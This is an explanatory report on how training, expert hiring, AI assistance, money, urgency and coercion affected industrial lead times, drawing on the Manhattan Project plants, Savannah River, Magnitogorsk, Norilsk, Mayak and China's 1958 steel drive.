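The third difficulty is that some faults are rare. Suppose a fault happens at a power station once every two years and five crews share the shifts. An operator will then see it about once in ten years. After three years in the job, the operator has only about a one-in-four chance of having seen it, and working longer hours would barely raise that chance.

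The outcomes of some accidents have depended on such gaps. In September 1977 a valve stuck open at the Davis-Besse reactor in Ohio. Despite misleading instrument readings, the operators worked out what was wrong and closed off the leak in about twenty minutes. The same kind of valve stuck open at Three Mile Island eighteen months later. Nobody had told the operators there about the earlier event. They took more than two hours to close off the leak, and much of the reactor core was destroyed.

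### What has worked?

Simulators are the best way to train people for rare faults. After Three Mile Island, American nuclear power stations had to train their staff on copies of their own control rooms, where an instructor can reproduce a fault such as a stuck valve every day. Operators now return for training roughly one week in six throughout their careers. A new operator therefore practises more emergencies in two years than an older one might have met in twenty. However, a simulator can reproduce only faults that someone has thought of, and it needs good data about the plant. Simulators are also less useful for toolmaking or hull welding, where much of the skill is manual.

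Hiring managers from other industries can work well. When Henry Kaiser's company opened a shipyard in Portland, Oregon, in 1941, its managers had previously built dams. They laid the first keel in May and delivered the ship around the end of the year. They already knew how to organise thousands of workers, cranes and deliveries, which was most of what the yard needed. For shipbuilding knowledge, they relied on a New York firm of naval architects, which had prepared the drawings, and an established shipbuilder, which was a partner in the early yards. Car-makers had a harder time with aircraft, whose designs kept changing.

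The most striking exceptions involved imported experts. Samsung announced in February 1983 that it would make advanced memory chips, and had a working one before the end of the year. It had been making simpler chips since the 1970s, bought the new design from the American company Micron, and hired Korean engineers who had worked for chip firms in the United States. Giving new graduates the same experience at home would have taken most of a decade. In 2003, engineers from Electric Boat, the American submarine builder, came to Barrow to help fix the Astute design. They arrived six years after the order, when the project was already late, and reduced the delay.

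All of these employers hired people who had already spent years learning elsewhere. One company or one small country can do this, but if every chipmaker or shipyard expands at once, hiring mainly moves the shortage from one employer to another and raises wages. There may still be some gain if experts move from places where they are little used. During the First World War, Charles Allen, whose methods TWI later adopted, trained more than 1,000 instructors for American shipyards. Most already knew a trade, so a six-week course was enough to turn them into teachers.

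### Does AI help beginners learn faster?

The clearest evidence comes from office work. *Generative AI at Work* (Brynjolfsson, Li and Raymond, 2025) studied about 5,000 customer-support staff at a software company that introduced an AI assistant, which suggested replies based on what the best staff had written. Staff who used it resolved about 15% more problems an hour on average, and the newest gained most. Those with two months in the job did as well as staff with more than six months who didn't have the assistant. The gains partly lasted when the system was down, so the staff had evidently learned something. The study was not a randomised trial, but the company introduced the assistant to different people at different times, which allows a fairly good comparison. The assistant was also much weaker than today's.

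Randomised trials of learning itself have had mixed results. *AI tutoring outperforms in-class active learning* (Kestin and colleagues, 2025) compared an AI tutor with a well-taught physics class at Harvard over two lessons. It reports that students learned about twice as much from the tutor, in less time. The researchers had carefully instructed the tutor to give one step at a time and not simply hand over answers.

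In *How AI Impacts Skill Formation*, Shen and Tamkin (2026) asked 52 programmers to learn an unfamiliar software library, half of them with an AI assistant that would write code if asked. The assisted group finished slightly sooner, but the difference could be due to chance. On a test immediately afterwards, they averaged 50%, compared with 67% for those who had worked without it. People who used the assistant mainly to ask for explanations did better than those who had it write the code.

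The last two results probably differ because people used the AI differently. Managers in a hurry will be tempted to have workers use it as the programmers did, since a novice who follows instructions from a screen can start producing at once. That may be sensible for a machine operator, as it was with Wright's 24-step sheets, but it is riskier for the person who has to find the fault when the instructions are wrong.

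None of the three studies involved physical equipment. A good AI tutor could do much of the explaining for trainee toolmakers and chip engineers, which would free experts for other work and ease the shortage of teachers. Apprentices would still need time at the machine, and chip engineers would still wait three months to see how their wafers came out.

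## How fast were the Oak Ridge and Hanford plants built, and what still took time?

The Manhattan Project, the American programme that made the first atomic bombs, got its main plants running ten weeks to 18 months after breaking ground. Several then needed months of repairs before they produced anything useful. The whole effort took just over two and a half years, from President Roosevelt's approval of full-scale plants on 28 December 1942 to the bombing of Hiroshima on 6 August 1945.

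The project could take almost anything it needed from other users, and by mid-1944 it was spending $100 million a month, according to Gosling's *The Manhattan Project* (2010). Its plants therefore give a rough idea of how much money and urgency could shorten lead times in the 1940s.

### What did each plant do?

An atomic bomb needs either uranium-235 or plutonium. Uranium-235 makes up only 0.7% of natural uranium. Nearly all the rest is uranium-238, which behaves the same way in chemical reactions but is about 1% heavier. Three plants at Oak Ridge, Tennessee, used this difference in weight to separate the two isotopes.

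Y-12 used magnets to enrich uranium. A beam of electrically charged uranium curved through a magnetic field inside a vacuum tank. The lighter uranium-235 curved more tightly and landed in a separate pocket. Each tank collected very little, so the plant needed hundreds of them, arranged in "racetracks" of up to 96. Alpha racetracks enriched the uranium to about 12%, and smaller Beta racetracks brought it to bomb grade.

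K-25 pumped uranium hexafluoride gas through a barrier full of microscopic holes. Lighter molecules move slightly faster, so slightly more of them get through. Molecules containing uranium-235 weigh 349 atomic mass units and those containing uranium-238 weigh 352, so one pass can raise the ratio of uranium-235 to uranium-238 by a factor of at most √(352/349), or 1.0043. Going from natural uranium to 90% uranium-235 multiplies that ratio by about 1,240, which would take about 1,660 perfect passes. Real barriers separate the molecules less well, and Historical Marker Project's *k 25 the gaseous diffusion plant Oak Ridge TN* gives about 3,000 passes for nearly pure uranium-235.

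Most of the gas also has to be recycled through the barriers. Nuclear Weapon Archive's *Chapter X. The Separation Of The Uranium Isotopes By Gaseous Diffusion* puts the volume passing through the first barriers at up to 100,000 times the volume that leaves the top. The plant was therefore a huge U-shaped building with legs half a mile long.

S-50 held liquid uranium hexafluoride in the narrow gap between a hot pipe and a cold one. Uranium-235 tended to collect near the hot pipe and rise. The plant's 2,142 columns raised the proportion of uranium-235 only from 0.71% to about 0.86%, but feeding this material to Y-12 could increase Y-12's output by about a fifth.

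The other plants made plutonium. Their reactors, then called piles, were large blocks of graphite with channels for uranium "slugs" sealed in aluminium cans. As a reactor ran, some of the uranium-238 turned into plutonium. Workers pushed the slugs out of the back into water, left them for several weeks to become less radioactive, and sent them to a separation plant. There, operators behind thick concrete walls dissolved the slugs by remote control and extracted the plutonium, about one kilogram from every four tonnes of uranium. X-10, at Oak Ridge, was an air-cooled pilot reactor that had reached 4 MW of heat by mid-1944. The three water-cooled reactors at Hanford, in Washington state, were designed for 250 MW each.

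### How long did each plant take?

| Plant | Approved | Ground broken | First ran | Useful output |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Y-12 | December 1942 | 18 February 1943 | autumn 1943 | 200 grams of partly enriched uranium by the end of February 1944, a bomb's worth by July 1945 |
| K-25 | December 1942 | September 1943 (main building) | February 1945 | feed for Y-12 from spring 1945 |
| S-50 | June 1944 | July 1944 | 16 September 1944 | all sections running by March 1945 |
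| X-10 | December 1942 | February 1943 | 4 November 1943 | plutonium samples from spring 1944 |
| Hanford | December 1942 | March 1943 (whole site) | 26 September 1944 | first plutonium at Los Alamos, 2 February 1945 |

The dates of first operation understate how long it took to get useful output from the plants. Y-12's first racetrack was being tested about eight months after ground-breaking, but accumulating enough uranium for one bomb took 29 months, even with K-25 and S-50 contributing.

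Gosling says the S-50 contractor got 90 days from 27 September to bring the plant into operation. September is probably a slip for June, since part of the plant was running by mid-September. The contractor only partly met the deadline, because leaks kept output low for months.

| Plant | Cost to the end of 1945, including operation ($ million) | Peak workforce |
|---|---|---|
| Y-12 | 478 | about 22,000 operating staff |
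| K-25 | 512 | about 25,000 builders, later 12,000 operating staff |
| S-50 | 16 | – |
| X-10 and its laboratories | 27 | about 3,000 builders |
| Hanford | 390 | 45,096 builders |

The Historical Marker Project puts the cost of the K-25 plant at $512 million, including about $54 million for running it. Building and running the town and central services at Oak Ridge cost another $156 million.

### When did work on the B Reactor begin?

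Hanford's first reactor, the B Reactor, started up late in the day on 26 September 1944. Accounts of how long it took to build differ by about four months, depending on which start date they use.

| Clock starts | What happened then | Months to start-up | Months to plutonium at Los Alamos |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 December 1942 | the Army told the chemical company DuPont to begin design and construction | 22 | 26 |
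| 7 June 1943 | usual date for the start of construction, probably preparation of the site | 15½ | 20 |
| 27 August 1943 | crews broke ground for the water-cooling plant | 13 | 17 |
| October 1943 | work began on the reactor building, after DuPont's designers released the plans | under 12 | 16 |
| February 1944 | work began on the pile itself | under 8 | 12 |

August is the best starting point for measuring construction time, because the reactor could not run without its cooling plant and the date marks a definite event. The 26 months from DuPont's instructions to the first delivery of plutonium are more useful for comparison with an ordinary factory. That is four months longer than the average in Mayer's survey of American companies in the 1950s, for a kind of plant that nobody had built before.

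After the reactor started, plutonium took another 129 days to reach Los Alamos, the New Mexico laboratory that designed the bombs. The uranium slugs had to spend weeks in the reactor and then weeks in water before chemists could process them. Extra workers could not shorten either wait, though the plant's managers could accept a smaller first batch.

### How did the project buy time?

General Leslie Groves, the Army engineer who ran the project, had overseen construction of the Pentagon. In October 1942 he told the reactor scientists to choose a design within a week, because he thought a wrong decision was better than none.

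Groves let construction start before the designs were complete. On 14 January 1943 he told Y-12's contractors that the first racetrack must be running by 1 July, although engineers were still changing the tanks. The builders broke ground a month before the contractors settled the main design, and the final version added the Beta stage to the original plan. At K-25, crews started on the main building without a working barrier to put in it. At Hanford, Groves approved the site in January 1943, before DuPont had chosen between helium and water to cool the reactors.

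Designing the plutonium plant alongside the research was wasteful. *Atomic Energy for Military Purposes (The Smyth Report)*, the official 1945 report reproduced by Atomic Archive, acknowledges that this led to confusion and inefficiency. It estimates that a large percentage of the results from the previous two years would never serve their original purpose.

The project also skipped most of its pilot plants or built them alongside the full plants. Normally a company tests a new process in a small plant and corrects its faults before designing the full one. In November 1942 the project's committees decided to go straight to full scale with the magnets, the gas barriers and the reactors. DuPont still insisted on X-10 as a pilot plant for plutonium, but construction at Hanford had been under way for about eight months when X-10 started up.

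X-10, the pilot plant for Hanford, took nine months to build. Y-12 had no pilot plant. Waiting for one that took as long would have delayed ground-breaking by at least nine months, while using untested equipment put the first four Alpha racetracks about four months behind schedule. By this rough estimate, skipping the pilot saved at least five months. Hanford did benefit from X-10, where tests showed, in time to change the chemistry, that the chosen process worked for extracting plutonium but not for concentrating it. Hanford therefore used a different process for concentration.

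Groves pursued several methods at once because nobody knew which would work. In the end, two of the three uranium plants, S-50 and K-25, enriched the uranium a little, and Y-12 finished enriching it. This approach was expensive. Y-12's Alpha racetracks closed in September 1945, less than two years after the first one ran, because K-25 could do their work more cheaply.

Ordering equipment early saved time. The Army's history of construction at Hanford, Manhattan District (1946), says buyers ordered scarce and slow-to-deliver equipment as soon as its design was far enough along. They bought structural and stainless steel far ahead of need and stored it. They also often split orders for similar items among several suppliers, so that one late factory would not hold up the whole order. The prime contractor alone placed about 47,000 purchase orders.

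Y-12 needed copper for its magnet coils, but other war work was using it, so the project borrowed nearly 15,000 tons of silver from the US Treasury. Silver conducts electricity slightly better than copper, and the Treasury was only storing it. The Treasury got the last of it back in 1970. Few countries have that much spare silver, but a substitute like this can remove a shortage very quickly when it is available.

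Priority over other users helped with nearly everything else. Hanford had the highest rating for materials, and DuPont could often get draft exemptions for key workers. In August 1944 the Army released 198 soldiers who were skilled pipefitters to work there. A second Army volume, Manhattan District (1947), says the pace of the work depended heavily on such priorities. It also describes a "gradual inflation of priorities" during the war. As more programmes gained high ratings, each rating gave less of an advantage, and the project needed higher ones to stay ahead. The project gained most of this time by making other users wait longer.

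The government also acquired land quickly. The search party took about two weeks to inspect possible sites for the plutonium plant. Groves approved Hanford on 16 January 1943, and a judge granted possession on 23 February. About 1,500 people lost their homes, some with two days' notice. The government argued with them about the price later, and 237 plots were still in dispute at the end of 1946. The Wanapum and other Native American peoples lost access to fishing grounds and graves. Secrecy kept the public and most politicians from objecting in time to delay the work.

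Willow Run had waited for worker housing, but at Hanford crews began putting up barracks in April 1943, before the date usually given for the start of work on the B Reactor. The construction camp cost nearly $38 million, about a tenth of the cost of the whole site. The Army had most of the camp torn down after the war.

### Why did K-25 take so long?

K-25 took longer than the others because of its barrier. The material needed millions of tiny holes of almost the same size, and it had to withstand both pressure and uranium hexafluoride, a gas that corrodes many metals and reacts violently with water. Nobody sold the gas, so one chemist interviewed in Atomic Heritage Foundation's *The K-25 Plant* made the first several hundred pounds in the country himself.

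Researchers at Columbia University had started on gaseous diffusion in 1940, and by the autumn of 1943 they could make good samples of barrier but not large quantities of reliable sheets. The best version was brittle and uneven. A factory in Decatur, Illinois, was already preparing to make that version when Groves ordered it in January 1944 to switch to a new one made from nickel powder. No one had yet shown that the new barrier would work in mass production. Usable barrier began to arrive in quantity later that year, and K-25 first ran in February 1945.

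Groves also scaled back K-25, which was originally meant to produce fully enriched uranium. In the summer of 1943 he cut the target to about 50% enrichment and dropped the most troublesome part of the plant, leaving Y-12 to finish the enrichment. The uranium K-25 supplied during the war was much less enriched than the new target.

Crews began preparing the site for K-25's large steam power station in June 1943. The station, rated at 238 MW according to the Department of Energy (2013), was almost complete a year later, more than six months before K-25 could use it. Building it so quickly did not bring K-25's first output forward, because the barrier was on the critical path.

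The idle steam did make S-50 possible. The physicist Philip Abelson had been developing thermal diffusion for the Navy, largely cut off from the Army's project, and was building a plant with 100 columns in Philadelphia. When Groves learned of his progress in the spring of 1944, he had the contractor build 21 copies of Abelson's set of columns and connect them to K-25's steam. S-50 could start running ten weeks after work began on its site because its design had been tested and the steam supply, the slowest part to build, was already there.

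### What went wrong at Y-12?

Y-12's first racetrack failed during trial runs in the autumn of 1943. Vacuum tanks leaked, and the magnets pulled some of them out of line. The worst fault was in the magnets, where rust and dirt in the cooling oil short-circuited the coils. Groves shut the racetrack down on 15 December and sent the coils back to Allis-Chalmers, the manufacturer, for cleaning.

The second racetrack started in mid-January 1944 but kept breaking down. The first four racetracks did not run together until April, nine months after the date Groves had originally set for the first one. The Beta building opened in March, but its equipment performed so poorly that engineers had to redesign it.

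In July 1943 the director of Los Alamos, Robert Oppenheimer, also raised the target, warning that a bomb would need three times as much material as earlier estimates had suggested. Groves responded by doubling the size of Y-12. As at Willow Run, part of the time between ground-breaking and useful output was therefore spent building a larger plant than first planned.

Y-12 was also difficult to staff. Tennessee Eastman, which ran the plant, had hired and trained nearly 5,000 people by the end of 1943, but they had never seen a working racetrack and made frequent mistakes. The company later divided the work so that each operator, often a young woman just out of a local high school, watched two control panels and adjusted the dials. By the spring of 1945 the plant needed almost 22,000 people. As at Wright Aeronautical, these narrow jobs were quick to learn, and specialists dealt with the faults.

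### How close did Hanford come to failing?

The uranium slugs nearly held up the first reactor. Each slug needed a leak-free aluminium can that fitted tightly enough to carry heat away. Water would corrode exposed uranium, and a burst can could jam in its tube and force a shutdown. Several methods failed before a DuPont researcher and his assistant tried sealing the slugs under molten solder, which kept air out.

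Workers at Hanford began producing canned slugs in June 1944, but at first only a few percent were acceptable. In August engineers lowered the temperature of one of the metal baths by 28 °C, and the acceptable share rose above 75%. Workers loaded the first slug into the B Reactor on 13 September. Canning therefore caused little or no delay, but it might have delayed the reactor by months if the improvement had come later.

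The reactor ran normally for about three hours before its power began to fall, and by the evening of 28 September it had shut itself down. It restarted the next morning, then lost power again. The cause was xenon-135, a gas that forms in a running reactor and absorbs the neutrons that keep the chain reaction going. The xenon builds up over several hours, and after the reactor stops, about half of it decays every nine hours. X-10, the small pilot reactor, had run at too low a power for anyone to notice the effect.

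The physicists had planned for about 1,500 tubes of uranium, but DuPont's engineers had added some 500 more as a precaution, despite complaints that this was a waste of time. Filling the extra tubes gave the reactor enough neutrons to overcome the xenon. Operators removed the first irradiated slugs on Christmas Day 1944. The second reactor, D, had been running with a full load since 17 December.

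It took about three months to understand the problem, load more uranium and irradiate the first batch. Some of that time may not have delayed plutonium production, because the first separation plant was finished only around December. But without the spare tubes, DuPont would probably have had to build a larger reactor. The B Reactor's pile took over seven months to build, so even with a quick redesign, a replacement could hardly have started running before the summer of 1945. In that case there would have been no plutonium for the test explosion in July or the bomb dropped on Nagasaki in August.

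### Why was it hard to keep workers at Hanford?

DuPont's recruiters interviewed 262,040 people for construction work at Hanford and hired 94,307, according to the Manhattan District. The workforce peaked at 45,096 in June 1944, so the recruiters had to hire about twice as many people as were ever on site at once. Unskilled labourers earned more than twice the usual rate. But the site was remote and dusty, most workers lived in crowded barracks, and they could not know why the work mattered because it was secret.

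A shortage of workers and drawings forced DuPont to stop work on the separation plants in the summer of 1943 and concentrate on the B Reactor. At the end of that year, the separation plants were only two huge holes in the ground. Skilled workers were scarcest. Four out of five welders who applied failed the entry test, which had to be strict because nobody could repair a joint inside a reactor once it was radioactive.

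Managers extended the working week to six days and paid for recruits' travel. They also opened shops and a dance hall and organised baseball. Money helped more once workers had somewhere tolerable to live. Turnover fell, and absenteeism dropped from 9.8% in November 1943 to 5.3% in September 1944.

Finding people to run the reactors was easier. Most of Hanford's operating staff came from DuPont explosives plants that had cut back production in 1943, and some trained at X-10 first. Training was another benefit of having a pilot reactor running early, even though its cooling system was different from Hanford's.

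### What did the project inherit?

The project depended on things that others had started years earlier. The most important were electricity, ore and experienced engineers.

Hanford needed about 100 MW of power. A high-voltage line between the Grand Coulee and Bonneville dams already crossed the site, and Grand Coulee alone had taken more than eight years from the start of construction to its first main generator. The Tennessee Valley Authority supplied much of Oak Ridge's electricity. By the end of the war, Oak Ridge was probably using about 1% of all the power generated in the United States. Gosling puts the share at one-seventh, but this can't be right, because one-seventh would have been more than 4,000 MW, many times the output of K-25's power station, which was then the largest of its kind in the world.

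The dams may have saved Hanford less time than their long construction suggests. K-25's power station shows that the government could have built enough coal-fired capacity for Hanford in about a year, while other crews worked on the reactor. But the boilers and turbines would have had to come from another war plant.

Losing the stocks of ore would have been much worse, because the old uranium mines had closed and were slow to reopen. The B Reactor alone needed about 200 tons of uranium metal by that September. Without the stocks, the first plutonium would probably have come one to two years later.

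DuPont's engineers would have been the hardest to replace. The company designed and built its own plants, had just built several explosives plants, and eventually put about 90% of its engineering staff and resources into the project. It could also call on suppliers such as General Electric and Westinghouse. Another large American company might have replaced DuPont after a delay of several months. A country with no such company would have had to train engineers and managers first, which takes most of a decade.

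These delays would have overlapped, so they can't be added together. The United States would probably have had its first bomb in 1946 or 1947 if it had had the same industry but no ready supply of power and ore. The Soviet Union started with far less when it copied Hanford at Mayak, but it knew that the process worked.

### How much slower was Savannah River?

The United States built a second large plutonium complex in the early 1950s, on the Savannah River in South Carolina, again with DuPont as the contractor. The project was urgent because the Soviet Union had tested its own bomb in 1949 and the Korean War had begun, but the government was not racing to finish before a world war ended.

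| Step | Hanford | Savannah River |
|---|---|---|
| DuPont starts work | December 1942 | August 1950 |
| Government settles on the site | January 1943 | November 1950 |
| Construction begins | March 1943 | February 1951 |
| First reactor starts | September 1944 | December 1953 |
| First plutonium delivered or shipped | February 1945 | December 1954 |
| Months from DuPont's start to first plutonium | 26 | 52 |
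| Peak construction workforce | 45,096 | about 38,600 |

Savannah River took twice as long, although by then DuPont knew how to make plutonium. Choosing the site took about four months instead of a few weeks, partly because officials considered more than a hundred places. Savannah River also had five reactors to Hanford's three, and its reactors used heavy water, a rare form of water that absorbs very few neutrons. DuPont had to build a plant to produce it. The project cost over $1 billion and needed steel and machinery during the shortages of the Korean War.

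The new design probably slowed Savannah River more than the calmer pace did. While DuPont was building Savannah River, the government built the C Reactor at Hanford, based on the wartime design. It took about 17 months, from June 1951 to November 1952, only slightly longer than the B Reactor. Savannah River's first reactor took 35 months from the start of work on the site. Once the crews had experience and the heavy water was available, the other four reactors started up within 15 months of the first.

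Hanford and Savannah River differed most in the time between starting the first reactor and delivering plutonium. At Hanford, plutonium reached Los Alamos about four months after the first reactor started. At Savannah River, it took a year, because the first separation plant, which used a new chemical process, did not open until November 1954. If DuPont had finished the Savannah River reactor six months sooner, the irradiated uranium would have been stored in water for six more months until the separation plant opened.

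## Did coercion shorten lead times further than money and urgency?

Coercion shortened some steps, but seldom the whole lead time. The Soviet and Chinese governments could take materials from other users, ignore much of the cost and order people to move. This let them start work sooner and build in places where few people would have gone by choice. But most of their plants took at least as long to reach steady output as American plants built under urgent conditions.

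| Project | Official target | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Magnitogorsk steelworks | whole plant complete by the end of 1932 | first iron in February 1932, about 45% of an enlarged plan built by 1938 |
| Norilsk nickel complex | 10,000 tons of nickel a year from 1938 | reached in about 1945 |
| Tank Factory 183, moved from Kharkov | 430 tanks in January 1942 | about 75 in January, about 380 in April |
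| Mayak plutonium plant | a plutonium bomb ready to test by January 1948 | reactor started in June 1948, bomb tested in August 1949 |
| China's steel drive | 10.7 million tonnes in 1958 | about 8 million tonnes of usable steel |

Many of these targets were never realistic, so missing them doesn't prove that a project was slow. Comparing the projects with similar ones elsewhere is a better test.

### Was Magnitogorsk built in a year or in three?

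The Soviet government founded Magnitogorsk in 1929, beside a mountain of iron ore in the southern Urals. According to Siegelbaum, in *Magnetic Mountain*, it modelled the city and its steelworks on those of Gary, Indiana, which it meant to outdo. John Scott, an American who worked at Magnitogorsk as a welder, wrote the fullest eyewitness account, which appears in Red Star Publishers' *The Story of Magnitogorsk*. He writes that crews broke ground for the main plant in early 1931 and that the first blast furnace produced iron on 1 February 1932. Sherover, in *Magnitogorsk*, dates the first iron to 4 February and says the furnace reached its planned output of 1,037 tons a day on 28 March.

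The Magnitogorsk furnace took about a year to build and less than two months to ramp up. But the first builders had arrived in 1929, and the site needed a railway and a dam before plant construction could begin. At Gary, US Steel broke ground in 1906 and lit its first furnace at the end of 1908. Measured from the first work on the site, both projects took between two and a half and three years. The Magnitogorsk furnace was also less finished than it seemed, and operators had to shut it down again the following year.

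The rest of the plant took much longer. In 1929 the government raised the planned capacity from 656,000 tons of iron a year to 2.5 million, and a later design included eight blast furnaces, due by December 1937. Only four were running in 1938, when construction almost stopped. The sixth started on Christmas Day 1943, according to Time's *Russia No. 6*. As at Willow Run, enlarging the project after it had begun caused part of the delay.

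About a quarter of a million people came to Magnitogorsk between 1928 and 1932. About three-quarters of them chose to come, often because they needed work and food. The rest were forced to come, many of them peasants the government had driven off their farms. The Guardian's *The secret history of Magnitogorsk, Russia's steel city* (2016) describes a couple with eight children who arrived in a boxcar in July 1931 and found tents and ramshackle barracks. Scott writes that people starved and froze during the construction drive of those years.

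Compulsion brought plenty of workers, but too few skilled ones. In early 1933 the site had 9,700 unskilled labourers, nearly twice as many as it needed, but only 58% of the bricklayers it needed. Untrained people laid bricks instead, and some of their walls fell down. Bricklaying got faster with practice. The same number of bricklayers took 30 days to line the first steelmaking furnace and 14 days to line the fourth.

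### How soon did the evacuated factories produce again?

Germany invaded the Soviet Union on 22 June 1941, and within days the Soviet government began moving factories east. It moved 1,523 large enterprises in 1941 and 1942, according to Seventeen Moments in Soviet History's *Wartime Evacuation of Soviet Civilians, 1941-1943*. Harrison (2008), in *Industry and the Economy*, estimates that these enterprises may have held up to an eighth of the country's industrial assets.

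The move of Factory 183, which made the T-34 tank, is unusually well dated.

| Date | Step |
|---|---|
| 13 September 1941 | order to leave Kharkov |
| 17 or 19 September | first train leaves |
| 19 October | last of 43 trains leaves |
| 18 December | first tank assembled at Nizhny Tagil, in the Urals |
| 31 December | 25 tanks completed |
| January 1942 | about 75 tanks |
| April 1942 | about 380 tanks |

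History of War's *T-34 Medium Tank Production* gives the dates of the order and the last train, and Мемориал Победа 79's *List of the stations* gives the date of the first tank. The January target of 430 tanks comes from an order translated in Tank Archives' *Order of the People's Commissariat of Defense #80-Mss* (2019). In Kharkov, the factory completed 939 tanks between July and its closure in October, or roughly 270 a month. The factory therefore resumed production three months after the order to move and passed its old rate after about seven months.

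Seven months is very fast, but the machines went into a huge railway wagon works that already had buildings, power and cranes, and the first tanks probably used parts brought from Kharkov. Only 10% of the workers and 20% of the engineers came with the equipment, and the early tanks were poor quality. For comparison, the American carmaker Chrysler signed a contract in August 1940 to build a tank factory on farmland near Detroit, and finished its first tank there about eight months later.

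Soviet plants could start even sooner when they only had to convert. The Chelyabinsk tractor works completed its first T-34 32 days after the order, in August 1942, because it had been making parts for the tank since late 1941. A shipyard in Gorky received its order on 1 July 1941 and delivered its first tanks in October. But only 5 of the 161 tanks it built that year had the intended diesel engine, which was scarce.

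National aircraft output fell during the move from more than 2,200 a month in the third quarter of 1941 to barely 1,000 in the fourth (Harrison 1992, *Barbarossa*). In December the country met 39% of its target for aircraft and 24% for aircraft engines. Deliveries to the air force averaged more than 2,100 aircraft a month over 1942 (Harrison 1994, *The Soviet Defense Industry Complex in World War II*), so production returned to its earlier rate some time that year. By then the share of aircraft factories in the east had risen from 7% to 77%.

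These averages include some very slow moves. One Kharkov factory was delivering tanks again after seven weeks, but other plants evacuated in 1941 were still idle at the end of 1942 because they had no workers. The receiving towns also often lacked housing, food and electricity. The relocation was not complete until after the winter of 1942–43, about a year and a half after it began.

### Why was Norilsk seven years late?

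Norilsk lies above the Arctic Circle in Siberia, on some of the world's richest nickel deposits. The ministry responsible for heavy industry did not want to build a nickel complex there, so in June 1935 the government gave the project to the NKVD, the secret police, which ran the Gulag prison camps. Ertz traces the project in *Building Norilsk*, using the camps' archives. The NKVD was to finish a railway to the river port of Dudinka by the end of 1936 and produce 10,000 tons of nickel a year from 1938.

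The first thousand or so prisoners arrived in 1935, but supplies did not keep up. Ships could reach the area only in the short summer. In 1936 a convoy of forty ships was delayed, and only 6,000 of the expected 22,700 tons of goods reached the settlement nearest to Norilsk. Another 15,000 tons spent the winter at a lake on the way. Additional prisoners also arrived late, so the project lost 400,000 days of work in the best building season.

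The rest of the project depended on the railway. It opened in October 1937 but was unfit for an Arctic winter, and goods did not move normally until September 1938. In the meantime, building materials sat in Dudinka. The project completed only 40% of the construction planned for 1937. Work sped up once the trains were running, and investment in 1938 was about twice the 1937 level.

Coulson (2013), in *Excerpt from The History of Mining*, dates the first nickel and copper to early 1939, a little over three and a half years after the decree. The nickel mines in Manalo's 2023 study took 3.9 years on average from the start of construction to first production, so Norilsk took about the average time, though in a much harder place than most. Production then grew very slowly, to 4,000 tons of refined nickel in 1943, and reached the original target in 1945, ten years after the decree instead of the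 planned three. Part of the delay came from a 1939 decision to refine the metal on site instead of sending it elsewhere.

About a third of a million prisoners passed through Norilsk between 1935 and 1953. They dug frozen ground with pickaxes and moved earth in wooden wheelbarrows, and guards sometimes gave the hardest work to the oldest and weakest. In 1942 one in five prisoners across the Gulag died of hunger, cold and overwork, according to Harrison. Managers also faced punishment. The police arrested Norilsk's first director in 1938, and a court sentenced him to death, then reduced the sentence to fifteen years. His successor met the investment plan that year, but he inherited a nearly finished railway. Ertz rejects the idea that only the Gulag could have built Norilsk.

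### What did Mayak gain from Hanford?

The Soviet Union built its first plutonium plant at Mayak, in the southern Urals, using prisoners and soldiers for much of the construction. The fairest comparison with Hanford starts from each country's first experimental chain reaction, because both had done the basic research by then.

| Step | United States | Soviet Union |
|---|---|---|
| First experimental chain reaction | December 1942 | December 1946 |
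| First production reactor starts | September 1944 | June 1948 |
| First plutonium delivered or separated | February 1945 | April 1949 |
| Months from chain reaction to production reactor | 22 | 17½ |
| Months from chain reaction to plutonium | 26 | 28 |

The Soviet reactor came four months sooner by this measure, but its builders had more help. They began work on the site in 1946, before their experimental reactor had run, because the Americans had already shown that the method worked. Spies had supplied details of the American reactors, and the United States had published an official account of the project in 1945. Soviet engineers ran the fuel channels vertically instead of horizontally, but they did not have to search for a workable process.

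Soviet teams also captured about 100 tonnes of uranium oxide in Germany in 1945. Igor Kurchatov, the project's scientific director, reportedly said that it saved about a year. The oxide contained roughly 85 tonnes of uranium, while the Mayak reactor needed 120 to 130 tonnes for its first load. German specialists helped turn the oxide into metal.

Mayak lost its lead after the reactor started, when it took about ten months to produce plutonium, compared with four at Hanford. Fuel partly melted in June and July 1948, water corroded the aluminium linings of the channels, and leaks soaked the graphite. In January 1949 operators began emptying the whole reactor to repair it. Uranium was too scarce to throw away, so workers recovered the irradiated slugs, sometimes by hand. Some suffered burns and radiation sickness, and Kurchatov received a dangerous dose.

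Coercion, or at least disregard for safety, probably saved time here, because protecting the workers properly would have required a longer shutdown or a wait for new fuel. The plant also dumped radioactive waste into the Techa River, which villages downstream used for drinking water.

### What did China's steel drive produce?

During the Great Leap Forward, China's government sped up construction without the skills to run what it built. In August 1958 leaders set a target of 10.7 million tonnes of steel for the year, double the 1957 output of 5.35 million. Officials sent peasants, students and office workers to build small furnaces, and within weeks they had built hundreds of thousands. At the peak, about 90 million people worked on the drive.

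In December the government announced output of 11.1 million tonnes, above the target. The following August it admitted that about 3 million tonnes, mostly from the small furnaces, was unfit for industrial use. The remaining 8 million was 50% more than in 1957, but it came mainly from proper steelworks. The small furnaces had a lead time of a few weeks but did almost nothing to relieve the steel shortage. They also took ore, fuel and transport, and often melted down household pots and tools.

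China's steel target for 1959 was originally at least 27 million tonnes, but output was just under 14 million. Output rose again in 1960, then collapsed to less than 7 million tonnes in 1962. It did not pass 10.7 million again until 1965. Taking so many people away from the 1958 harvest contributed to a famine that killed between 15 and 45 million people, though the state's seizure of grain and reorganisation of farming probably did more harm.

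### Which steps did compulsion speed up?

Coercion worked best for relocating people and moving earth. *The Economy of the OGPU, NKVD and MVD* describes the Gulag's economy as built around big construction and mining projects that needed large numbers of unskilled workers.

By the start of 1935, more than 150,000 prisoners were building one Siberian railway and 196,000 were digging a canal from Moscow to the Volga, according to *The Economy of the OGPU, NKVD and MVD of the USSR, 1930-1953*.

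Installing equipment could also go much faster in an emergency. In late 1941 a tank works in Chelyabinsk needed a large press, which normally took four to six months to set up. Harrison retells a manager's memoir in which the crew slept beside the machine, worked without the usual breaks and finished within two weeks. However, the foundations were already in place, and the manager may have exaggerated. The crew also seem to have worked willingly, so this is better evidence for urgency than for coercion.

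Priority for materials helped the factories that received it but seriously harmed everyone else. The share of rolled steel going to the Soviet defence industry rose from 13% in 1940 to 49% in 1942. But total output of basic materials and power fell to between a third and a half of the pre-war level, partly because the government had taken so much from civilian industry. Arms factories then risked stopping for lack of metal, electricity or food for their workers.

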